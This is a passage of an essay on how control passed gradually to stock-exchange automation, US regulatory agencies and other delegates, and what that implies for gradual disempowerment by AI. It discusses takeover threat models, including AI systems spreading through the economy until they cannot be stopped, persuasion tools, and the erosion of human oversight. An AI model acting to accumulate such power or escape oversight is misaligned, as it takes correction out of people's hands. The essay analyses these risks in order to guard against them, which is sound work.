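# Gradual transfers of control to bureaucracies, central banks, markets and algorithms, and what they show about drawing a line for AI

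## Handing over control, and why it matters for AI

In a transfer of control, another body, a market or a machine takes over decisions that one person or body used to make. This can happen in law, as when a parliament gives a central bank the right to set interest rates, or only in practice, as when a loan officer stops questioning credit scores. Over the past century people have transferred control to regulatory agencies, central banks, currency markets, trading programs and scoring formulas, mostly in small steps. It is often hard to say at which step, if any, they lost oversight of the decisions they had handed over.

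The New York Stock Exchange shows the difficulty on a small scale. Traditionally, people called specialists executed each trade by hand on the trading floor, but by 2009 computers did most of that work. The time to fill a small order fell from about ten seconds in January 2005 to under one second in October 2009, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010).

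It is hard to name the day on which people stopped being in charge of trading on the New York Stock Exchange. In late 2006 the exchange introduced Hybrid, a system that filled most orders automatically unless the customer chose otherwise. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, credit Hybrid with an abrupt drop in the time taken to fill an order, from ten seconds to less than one. But the exchange had taken electronic orders since 1976 and had filled some of them automatically since 2000, and it moved stocks to Hybrid in batches over almost four months, as Hendershott and Moulton described in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (2007). Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, found that the exchange also deliberately kept human traders for crises and for the opening and close of each day. A specialist whose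 stock moved to Hybrid in October 2006 had less control the following week than before, but still had some.

The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence (AI), with more at stake. Late in 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover to AI a terrible idea, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, rejected governance by AI for the same reasons he rejects autocracy. *Are We At Risk Of Letting AI Make Decisions?* (Mousicos, 2026) reported both remarks and noted that AI companies and their customers nevertheless keep working towards more autonomous systems. A principle like Altman's is much harder to apply to ten thousand software purchases, each of which automates a little more of some clerk's work, than to a proposal that software should take over a ministry all at once. If control can be lost in small steps, nobody may be able to say which purchase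 breaks a rule against losing it.

Gradual disempowerment is researchers' name for the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small adoptions of AI, without a sudden takeover. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline could be too subtle for anyone to detect before human authority has gone. It also repeats a 2025 call by Kulveit and colleagues for research to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened. The need for such research suggests that these thresholds are hard to see.

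History may help, because people handed decisions to powerful artificial things long before AI. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that people have been building artificial agents for centuries, and that the modern ones are states and corporations. He takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as an "artificial man" made of people. On this view, states resemble AI in their ability to act on a scale beyond any individual, not in their intelligence. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members, and wanted a state that would run whether its ruler was clever or foolish.

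Runciman accepts that the Roman Republic and the Catholic Church were such agents long before modern states and corporations. But he thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with Rome, mainly because people can copy them, since much the same blueprint works in Denmark and in South Korea. So he calls them the forerunners of AI, and also its begetters, because it took their power to build thinking machines. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Smith concludes that people will have to repair their relations with the state and the corporation to live decently with AI.

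Runciman concedes that the comparison is weakened by the fact that states and corporations consist of human beings and have never entirely escaped their human origins. An official, for example, can refuse an order. The thesis also fits currency markets badly, because such a market is hardly an agent at all. Still, if Runciman is right, people decided long ago to hand great power to things that are not human, and the open question is how much control over it they kept.

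### What control is

Finding that out requires a definition of control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what people would lose. Most describe only a failure to constrain an AI system. On Chin and colleagues' account, people are in control when they can set goals they can plausibly attain and then reliably attain them, provided that the goals would not have come about anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless, and nobody who plays fair controls a lottery, because they can't win it reliably.

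They distinguish the entity that sets a goal, such as a person, a firm or a government, from the system it uses to pursue that goal, such as a thermostat, a fleet of trucks or a civil service. Control then has four requirements.

1. The entity must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop making sense. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight. A traveller who cannot let go of the original plan may lose the whole trip.
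2. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the room, switches the heating on or off, and measures again.
3. The system needs enough capacity to meet the disturbances that come at it, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Capacity that the system never uses does not count, as with a boiler that somebody has set never to run at full power.
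4. Where the system has parts with goals of their own, those goals must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company does not steer its trucks. It relies on drivers who, given their pay and instructions, want to bring the parcels on time. If a driver makes off with the load, the driver is in control and the company is not.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to someone and exists at different levels. Both qualifications are important for the history. If the iceberg had opened only four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably kept control of the ship. With a fifth compartment open, they lost the ship. Some passengers who survived lost their belongings and missed their planned arrival date, but still achieved the more important goals of staying alive and reaching America.

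An entity is in control of a goal if the goal is plausible and some system available to the entity gives it a high chance of success. It can be in control of one goal but not another, even when the second is a step towards the first. So we can't answer whether people have lost control without specifying which people and which goals. On the stock exchange, for example, specialists lost control over individual trades in the same months that investors who wanted a quick sale gained some control.

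The notation also obscures the fact that reliability comes in degrees, because the function returns only yes or no. Chin and colleagues deliberately set no figure for reliability, leaving that to whoever sets the goal and to the circumstances. An engineer may be content with equipment that works 95% of the time, but a patient on a ventilator would not be. An observer can therefore use the definition to decide what to look at, but not to determine the point at which control ends.

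### Four tests of control

In most of this history, a principal, such as a parliament, an investor or a bank, hands a decision to a delegate, such as an agency, a program or a formula. The requirements above lead to four questions about this arrangement. Is the principal allowed to overrule the delegate? Can it see what is happening? Can it act in time? And what would it lose by taking control back?

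The right to overrule follows from the need to reset goals, since a principal who can no longer change the instructions has handed over the goal as well as the task. Seeing what the system does is the sensing part of the loop. Acting in time combines intervention with capacity, because an intervention that comes after the damage fails in the same way as the thermostat that takes one reading a year. How hard it is to take control back also depends on capacity, specifically on whether the principal could replace the system with another.

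A woman who owns a shop hires a manager to run it. On the day she hires him, she passes all four tests. The contract lets her reverse any of his decisions, and she reads the accounts every evening. He orders stock once a week, so she has time to stop a bad order. She ran the shop herself until last month and could do so again tomorrow. Ten years later the contract is the same, but she sees only a yearly summary, and he orders stock every morning before she is awake. The suppliers deal only with him and the prices are in his head, so dismissing him would mean closing for weeks. She still has the right to overrule him, which is a yes-or-no matter. The other three tests are matters of degree, and she has lost most of what she had on those, although nobody took it from her.

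The owner still has formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. But the manager now has real authority, because the manager's choice is the one that settles the matter. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader describes the same split in offices that use AI. A recruiter approves a shortlist, but software has already chosen and ranked the candidates on it. This is an illustration, not a measurement.

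The tests also interact. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills an overseer needs. It is a position paper that relies on earlier research into automation. If they are right, overseers notice less with each year of delegation, and returning to doing the work by hand gets harder.

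The tests don't cover whether the delegate wants what the principal wants, which is the fourth of Chin and colleagues' requirements. An owner who fails every test may still be well served by a devoted manager. The tests also take the principal's goals as given. An owner who after ten years simply wants whatever her manager suggests might pass all four tests, yet it would be odd to call her fully in control.

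### Delegation, loss of oversight and harm

People often run together handing over a decision, losing oversight of it and coming to harm. Any of these can happen without the others.

Delegation by itself is ordinary. Chin and colleagues observe that no entity ever has absolute control, partly because anyone who works through others gives some of it away. They also draw on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's idea that giving up control at a lower level can strengthen it at a higher level. A shepherd with a good dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and a manager who dictates every step to a team of experts may get a worse solution than one who leaves them alone.

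Oversight can also fail when nobody has delegated anything. If a court receives more AI-generated fake evidence than its judges can check, oversight fails even though the judges haven't handed any decision to a machine and no machine has gained control of the court. Such a loss may not hurt anyone, at least not immediately, just as a thermostat can break on a mild day without anyone getting cold.

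Harm can also occur while oversight is intact. The shop owner may read her manager's order for a thousand umbrellas, think it over, approve it, and lose her money in a dry summer. Chin and colleagues' definition would include some cases like this, since a person who keeps deciding badly will not reach her goals. The narrower term "loss of oversight" is more useful for a history of delegation. A principal has lost oversight to the extent that it does badly on the four tests, regardless of the outcome.

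*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes similar distinctions at the scale of a civilisation. It reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for a loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation is going that people have no realistic means of ever reversing. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous. Dependence, temporary delegation and passing interruptions of control do not meet the definition. In terms of the four tests, taking back control would have become permanently impractical. The definition avoids classing ordinary delegation as catastrophe, but it is of little use in deciding when to stop, because nobody can observe permanence while events are still under way.

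On the stock exchange, too, delegating control did not necessarily cause harm or end oversight. The delegation is documented, but the evidence on harm is mixed. Hendershott and Moulton found that Hybrid made trading faster but also more expensive, and the SEC stated that its figures were not meant to show whether long-term investors were better or worse off. Specialists could hardly step into a trade that was over in less than a second, but the exchange kept some oversight through price limits built into Hybrid. When a stock moved too fast in either direction, automatic trading in it stopped and the floor auction took over again.

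## What it means to name the point at which control was lost

A gradual loss of control is hard to date largely for the same reason that it is hard to say when grains of wheat become a heap. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one, so it seems that a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) mentions similar everyday cases, such as the dieter who doesn't care about the effect of one more chocolate.

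To apply the puzzle to delegation, imagine an organisation that makes 1,000 decisions of roughly equal weight and hands them to a machine one at a time. Nobody reviews the decisions it has handed over, and nobody could easily take them back.

1. With 0 of the 1,000 decisions delegated, people are in control.
2. Delegating one more decision never ends control. If people are in control with *n* decisions delegated, they are still in control with *n* + 1.
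3. Therefore, with all 1,000 decisions delegated, people are still in control.

The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from applying premise 2 a thousand times. The argument also works in reverse. People are not in control when all 1,000 decisions are delegated, and taking back one decision never restores control, so they are not in control even when they make every decision themselves. A software vendor could use the argument to defend every sale, and an opponent could reverse it to condemn even the first.

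If people are in control at 0 and not at 1,000, there also seems to have to be a last number at which they are in control. So apparently anyone who uses the word "control" has to draw a line in the series but can't.

The puzzle arises only if the cases form a series along the dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases differ only slightly, and the word is true of one end and false of the other. Real histories may not meet these conditions. If the 400th decision is whether to switch the machine off, delegating it is a large step, and anyone can name it. If the organisation could take everything back tomorrow, it may still be in control after delegating all 1,000 decisions, like the shepherd with a good dog.

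### What is wrong with the argument

Most philosophers who think the paradox has a solution reject premise 2. A few reject the starting point and hold that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. Chin and colleagues note a similar position about technology, in which some writers argue that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. This avoids the paradox, but it implausibly implies that the shop owner was no more in control on the day she hired her manager than ten years later.

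Philosophers who reject premise 2 disagree about what is wrong with it, and the answer affects whether anyone could have named the point at which control ended.

Epistemicists think premise 2 is false. They hold that there is an exact number, say 612, such that people are in control with 612 decisions delegated but not with 613, and that nobody can find out what it is. *What makes it a heap?* (Williamson 1996) describes this as the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that speakers cannot locate. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) explains that, on this view, there are no real borderline cases between the bald and the non-bald, only a sharp division whose location people don't know.

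Williamson explains this ignorance by a margin for error. People judge baldness or control inexactly, so they can know that the word applies to a case only if it also applies to very similar cases. At 612 this condition fails, because people are no longer in control at 613. An observer who says at 612 "we are still in control" is right, but only by luck. A historian who later picks out the 613th step can't know that it was decisive either, because she would have to know that people were still in control just before it. So on this view, people could at best guess the point at which control was lost, whether at the time or later.

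Many people find it hard to believe that anything could fix the boundary at exactly 612. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody could recognise the right formula even if they came across it, because they could check it only against boundaries they don't know.

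Another epistemicist, Graff Fara, has a useful explanation of why premise 2 looks convincing. When people compare two nearly identical cases, telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth, so they treat the two as the same. The boundary shifts with their interests and is never between the two cases they are comparing. Whether or not she is right about boundaries, this seems a fair description of a manager who approves one more piece of software because it is much like the last.

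Supervaluationists think the word "control" has an incomplete meaning that can be made exact in many acceptable ways, so nobody is ignorant of where the line falls. The philosopher Kit Fine applied this idea to vagueness in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Suppose every acceptable way of making "control" exact puts the line between 400 and 700 delegated decisions. A statement is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither.

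"People are in control with 100 decisions delegated" is then true, and "people are in control with 550 delegated" is neither true nor false. "Some step ended control" is true, because every exact definition picks out a step. But "the 613th step ended control" is not true, because only one definition picks out that step. So Premise 2 is false as a general claim, although no single instance of it is false. Mount Everest has an edge in the same sense, because its summit is part of the mountain and the valley floor is not, but the mountain doesn't stop at any particular millimetre of the slope.

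On this account, someone could have correctly said in advance that some step would end control, but not which one, even with more research. A legislature could adopt an exact definition of control and then name the step, but it would be choosing the point rather than discovering it.

Critics find it strange that "some step ended control" can be true when "this step ended control" is not true of any step. Some defenders accept this oddity because they think the theory does better overall than its rivals. Fine himself later proposed a different approach, in which vagueness concerns a range of cases, not just a single one.

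Degree theorists hold that "people are in control" becomes gradually less true. Suppose its truth value is 1 (wholly true) when nothing has been delegated, falls by 0.001 with each decision, and reaches 0 (wholly false) at the end. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, when the second half of an "if … then" statement is less true than the first, the statement's truth value is 1 minus the difference. Each instance of premise 2 therefore has a truth value of 0.999, which is close enough to 1 that people readily accept it. But a thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1, which is the difference between full control and none.

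If control fades gradually, there is no exact point at which it was lost. Someone could still have said roughly how much had been lost, or when it was being lost fastest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency by degree, on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but offers the scale only as a rough guide, without calibration or a universal threshold.

The main difficulty is justifying the numbers. A single scale also assumes that any two situations can be compared, which is doubtful even for colours, since one red patch may be brighter and another closer to pure red. Similarly, a principal who sees everything but acts too slowly may be neither more nor less in control than one who can act at once but sees little.

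Diana Raffman instead holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places. Considering younger and younger ballerinas, one competent speaker may stop calling them "old" at 33 and another at 32, and neither is mistaken. If "in control" works like this, many people could have named a point at which control was lost, but none could have shown that someone who named a neighbouring point was wrong.

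### Exact points and borderline zones

For someone trying to date a loss of control, these theories differ less than they first appear to. Under all of them, no one can know that the 613th step was the decisive one, but there are clear cases on either side of the unclear ones. Philosophers call the unclear ones borderline cases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers count a word as vague insofar as it has such cases. It is reasonable to ask for the borderline zone in the history of a delegation, rather than a single step. This zone is the stretch in which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that people have lost control.

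The zone has no exact edges either. Nobody can say which grain first makes a pile a borderline heap, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. It therefore makes no more sense to demand exact dates for the start and end of the zone than for the loss of control itself. But an observer can name a moment when people were clearly in control and a later one when they clearly were not. In the example, "somewhere between 100 and 950" is true and informative, though a narrower range would be more useful.

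It also matters when an observer has to be able to say that control was lost. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) represents a man who may be losing his hair as a set of snapshots by several observers, and assumes that no observer finds him bald in one snapshot and not bald in the next. An observer who only compares today with yesterday will therefore never report a change. But an observer who keeps the old snapshots can compare today with ten years ago and report a change before the man is completely bald.

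So vagueness alone doesn't stop people from recognising a loss of control while it is happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests a similar approach to AI, using long-running studies or time-series forecasts that might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects. Historians have the advantage of knowing whether anyone later reversed a step, but hindsight also makes events look more foreseeable than they were.

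The law often gives an exact date, because a statute comes into force on a particular day. That date settles who has formal authority, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority can persist while effective influence disappears. The shop owner's contract never changed, so her loss of control has no legal date. A new law can also change formal authority without changing who has control, when it merely recognises what officials have been doing for years.

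A formal right to object may speed up the transfer of control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls this "legitimacy laundering": an institution sets up official channels for challenging its decisions, appears to take objections seriously, and so gains the legitimacy to delegate more. This is a proposed mechanism, not a finding, but it is a good reason not to treat an appeals procedure as proof that anyone still has control.

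Finally, both control and the date of its loss depend on which principal is meant. What that principal could still do about the loss also matters, and this point has caused a dispute about AI.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover* (October 2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, which he defines as the day on which people who work to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He says that people who ask when AI will take over usually imagine a different date, the day on which AI systems hold political power and order humans about. The point of no return could come years before any AI system governs anything.

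He gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI system that is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, limited AI systems have spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power. In the third, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

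The argument is meant to help people plan. Someone choosing a career may reject a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results if AI will take over in ten. But if the point of no return comes in five, an eight-year plan is also too slow. Kokotajlo concedes that influence might fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that the fading may already have begun.

A reader objected in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover* that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. The reader gave the example of a falling ball, where the moment it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what net is available to catch it.

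The comment gives the strength of the net as a force, but gravity pulls on the ball with the same force throughout the fall. What grows is the ball's momentum, so the example needs a net that can withstand only a certain momentum, *p*. A ball of mass *m* dropped from rest has speed *gt* after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Its momentum is then *mgt*, ignoring air resistance. The net holds as long as this is no more than *p*, so the point of no return comes at

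*t* = *p* / (*mg*).

For a ball of 1 kg and a net that withstands 20 kg m/s, the point of no return comes after about 2.0 seconds. With a net that withstands 40 kg m/s, it comes after about 4.1 seconds, although the fall is the same. From a height of 100 metres, the ball lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 kg m/s, so a net that withstands 45 kg m/s could catch it at any moment, and there would be no point of no return before the ground. The time needed to spread the net also matters. If the weakest net takes a second to spread, someone has to start within about 1.0 second of the ball's release.

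Kokotajlo agreed with the objection but thought his post had largely allowed for it, because he had defined the point relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence to lose. The reader still objected that a takeover is a physical event with a definite date, whereas a point of no return depends on assumptions about what people could have done. The reader also thought influence was too complicated to disappear at one point, and suggested that some was lost when OpenAI started up and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on making AI safe. Kokotajlo replied that he measured the loss from the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return is when they lose most of what remains.

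The reader was logically right that saying who "we" are is not enough, because the same group can have weak or strong means. The concept is still useful, since people can often say what means they have, though they have to be realistic about them. Another participant in the discussion noted that if "could" covers anything physically possible, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code for a safe superintelligence.

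Climate scientists have calculated a point of no return of this relative type. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the latest year in which action can still keep warming within a chosen limit with a chosen probability. For a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, the paper puts that year at 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rises by 2% a year. If the share rises by 5% a year, the deadline is ten years later, the University of Oxford reported. The faster policy corresponds to the stronger net. The European Geosciences Union's page *The point of no return* also illustrates an outer limit with an extreme case in which all greenhouse gas emissions stop instantly. If even that would not keep warming within the chosen limit, no policy for cutting emissions can succeed.

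Nobody can do a comparable calculation for human control over AI, because there is no agreed measure of influence to use in place of temperature. Political will is especially hard to include in such a calculation. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* introduces a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn powerful AI systems off but no longer have the geopolitical will to do it. A commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so a lack of it today is not a point of no return. The author replied that the term meant a situation in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern is left. That answers the objection in principle, but it would be very hard to tell such a situation from a temporary lack of will.

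*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is more explicit about the means of recovery. It defines a "reversibility threshold" as the point beyond which institutions can't rebuild lost human skills through their normal processes, because rebuilding would cost too much compared with carrying on with AI. The threshold moves as AI improves and institutions delegate more. Because it covers only normal processes, a government that had passed it might still recover control through an emergency effort.

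### What would count as naming the point

A successful answer would say who lost control and give a bounded period in which they lost it, one that someone could have recognised at the time. An exact date is too much to expect from the historical cases.

The zone is bounded if the principal clearly had control at some earlier moment and clearly lacked it at a later one. The four tests help to identify these moments, since a principal may keep the right to overrule long after it has lost the ability to act in time. If nobody can find a clear case on the later side, the principal may never have lost control. A zone is recognisable at the time if people could have identified it from what they could then observe, even if nobody looked. The answer also has to specify what the principal could still have done, because a parliament that could regain control by passing an ordinary law is in a different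 position from one that would have to close the banks for a month.

The specialists on the New York Stock Exchange come close to meeting this standard. If their goal was to execute small orders by hand, the zone runs roughly from 2000, when the exchange began to fill some orders automatically, to the end of the move to Hybrid. A specialist could see the change in his own stocks. If the principal is the exchange instead, there is no such zone in those years, because the exchange had chosen the system and kept some oversight through the price limits.

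## Who may decide and who does decide: American regulatory agencies

A legislature can abolish an agency it created by passing another law, so on paper it gives up very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how real authority can still pass to a better-informed subordinate while formal authority stays with the principal. The principal may reverse any of her subordinate's decisions, but if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, reversing him would probably make things worse, so she approves what he proposes.

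### How a right to overrule loses its effect

In the model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some are so harmful that neither would pick a project without information. With probability *E*, the principal learns what each project would bring and chooses her favourite. The agent learns this with probability *e*. If only the agent learns this, the principal approves his favourite. If neither does, no project goes ahead. The principal always has formal authority, but the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

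Both probabilities depend on effort. Let *B* be what the principal gains from her favourite project, and let *α*, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the agent's favourite. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

If she investigates a little more, she gets *B* more often, but in those extra cases she gives up the *eαB* she could have expected from leaving the agent alone. She therefore investigates until the marginal cost of doing so reaches (1 − *αe*)*B*, so she investigates more when she trusts the agent less. The agent, who gets *b* from his own preferred option, works until his marginal cost reaches (1 − *E*)*b*. The more she investigates, the less he works, because she is more likely to overrule whatever he finds. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations give their heads more to oversee than they can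 manage, because an overloaded boss can't stifle her subordinates' initiative. So a legislature that fails to keep up with its agencies has not necessarily made a mistake.

Suppose a legislature can review 500 agency decisions a year and picks them at random. If the agencies make 1,000 decisions, it can review only half of them, and a review doesn't always uncover the facts, so *E* is at most 0.5. Suppose also that the agencies know the facts in 90% of cases, so *e* is 0.9.

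| Decisions a year | Highest possible *E* | Legislature decides | Agencies decide | Nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 4,050 | 450 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 44,550 | 4,950 |

The legislature makes the same 500 decisions in every row of the table and may overrule the agencies on all the others, so its formal authority never changes. No single added decision changes *E* much. Going from 1,000 decisions to 1,001, for example, lowers it by about 0.0005. The agencies start to decide more than the legislature at 1,056 decisions a year here, but nothing in the legislature's work would feel different that year, and the figure would change if the agencies knew more or less.

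The example overstates the legislature's helplessness, because a sensible legislature would review the 500 most important decisions. It also leaves out how far the two sides agree. With 50,000 decisions and an *α* of 0.8, the legislature can expect about 72% of what it would get by making every decision itself with full knowledge. With an *α* of 0.2, it can expect about 19%. It has lost the same amount of real authority in both cases, but the loss matters much less in the first.

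A right can also lose its effect because its holder stops using it. In Britain a bill becomes law only when the monarch assents. According to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent*, the monarch may still refuse, although assent is now a formality. The last refusal came in March 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill to set up a militia in Scotland. She acted on her ministers' advice, so even that decision may not really have been hers.

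When Queen Anne refused assent to a bill in 1708, nobody could have known that no monarch would do so again. Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, recounts that George V very nearly refused the Irish Home Rule Bill in 1914, until ministers talked him out of it. In 2019 some people suggested that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse a Brexit bill that Parliament had agreed on. PSA Parliaments' *Braking the law* (2020) concludes from what followed that the veto is now a dead letter. If so, it may have been unclear for as long as three centuries whether the monarch could still refuse a bill. Even the date of Anne's refusal depends on the calendar, because the English year then began on 25 March, which put the refusal in 1707.

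### Five candidate dates

The history of American regulation has more dates to point to, and one could argue for at least five different years as the one when elected politicians lost control of it.

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. The President could dismiss its five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounted in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It was the first modern agency independent of the President, so 1887 is the natural date for the origin of this transfer of control. But the early commission was weak, and Congress did not let it set maximum railway rates until 1906.

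In 1914 Congress gave the same protection to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members serve seven-year terms. Congress told them to prevent "unfair methods of competition" and largely left them to decide what that meant.

In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld limits on the President's power to remove FTC commissioners, and Congress then created one independent agency after another. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote a concurrence in *Slaughter*, thinks the 1935 ruling also encouraged Congress to give agencies broader powers. Until then, a power Congress gave an agency might in practice have gone to the President, who could replace the people in charge.

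The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required most agencies to publish proposed rules, invite comments and defend their decisions in court. The act restrained the agencies, but it also gave them a regular procedure for making rules, which confirmed that they would keep making them. In the same year Congress told its committees to keep "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies, so 1946 could equally be seen as the year politicians regained some control.

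In 1984, in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. This moved power to agencies mainly from the courts, which took it back in 2024 when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*.

No single principal lost control on all five dates. The President lost the right to dismiss certain officials, judges lost the final say on what some statutes mean, and Congress wrote most of the laws that delegated the power. A historian who wants a single date for the loss of control must first decide whose loss to date.

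### The people who objected at the time

Several people raised the alarm at the time. In Britain, where ministries were also making more rules, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Hewart, published *The New Despotism* in 1929. He accused civil servants of escaping both Parliament and the courts through statutes that let ministers make law by order and kept judges from reviewing the result. In 1932, a government committee under Lord Donoughmore accepted that there was a risk of abuse and asked for safeguards, including closer scrutiny by Parliament, but it considered delegated lawmaking legitimate and unavoidable in a modern state.

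In 1937 the Brownlow Committee, which President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed to study the management of the government, complained of a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government, a haphazard deposit of irresponsible agencies". Gorsuch quotes the phrase with approval. The committee counted a dozen agencies independent of the President. The Brookings Institution, in a report for the Senate that year, also found large fields of government almost outside the President's direct control. Congress nevertheless left the main regulatory commissions alone when it let Roosevelt reorganise the executive branch in 1939.

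These warnings show that observers could see the transfer as it happened. They are poor evidence of when control was lost, partly because Hewart was a judge defending the courts and the Brownlow Committee worked for the President. Those who gained from the change described it differently. The 1935 ruling that reportedly infuriated Roosevelt delighted James Landis, a leading advocate of independent agencies.

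### How much Congress may give away

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so judges have to decide whether a particular law gives too much of that power to an agency.

The usual test for whether Congress may delegate a power comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust tariffs to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 1935 it struck down two other delegations. One let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state limits, without saying when he should. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries.

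Those are still the only two statutes that the Court has struck down for delegating too much. The Harvard Law Review comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) called the doctrine "remarkably lax". It seems more likely that the test doesn't show where the line is than that Congress has stayed on the right side of it for some 90 years while giving agencies power over most of the economy.

The Court came close to admitting this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health. A lower court wanted a criterion for how much pollution was too much. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, replied that the Court had never demanded one. He said the guidance an agency needs depends on how much power it has. It needs none to define a "country elevator"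 (a kind of grain store), but substantial guidance to set standards for the whole national economy. Scalia had already argued in a 1989 dissent that, since every statute leaves something to the judgement of those who apply it, disputes about excessive delegation are disputes about degree. He inferred that judges should almost never second-guess Congress on how much to delegate. The inference is understandable, but it means courts would rarely resist a series of small delegations.

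The latest attempt to revive the nondelegation doctrine failed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The challengers objected that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) too much discretion in setting the payments, and that the commission had passed part of the job to a private company. According to The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change*, the court of appeals held that the combination of the two arrangements was unlawful, without finding either unlawful by itself. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, concluding that "no impermissible transfer of authority has occurred" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation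 Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, 2025).

The court of appeals had tried to count steps together, as anyone worried about gradual transfers would want. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that two complaints which each fail do not add up to one that succeeds. If that were always true, no series of acceptable steps could ever break the rule. But her narrower reason was that the two complaints concerned different things, so one did not make the other worse. She contrasted them with a 2010 case in which the Court had objected to two layers of protection against dismissal, each of which weakened the President's control over the same officials. Her distinction is sensible, since steps accumulate only if they go in the same direction.

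The challengers also wanted a numerical limit on how much money the FCC could raise. Such a rule would have been easy to apply, but it would not have measured how much power Congress had given away. Kagan pointed out that a law with an absurdly high cap would pass, while one that tightly constrained the agency without a figure would fail.

### Who may dismiss the commissioners

The other attempt to draw a line began when Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner who had once called his own agency a "bureaucracy gone insane". Roosevelt's one-line letter gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay.

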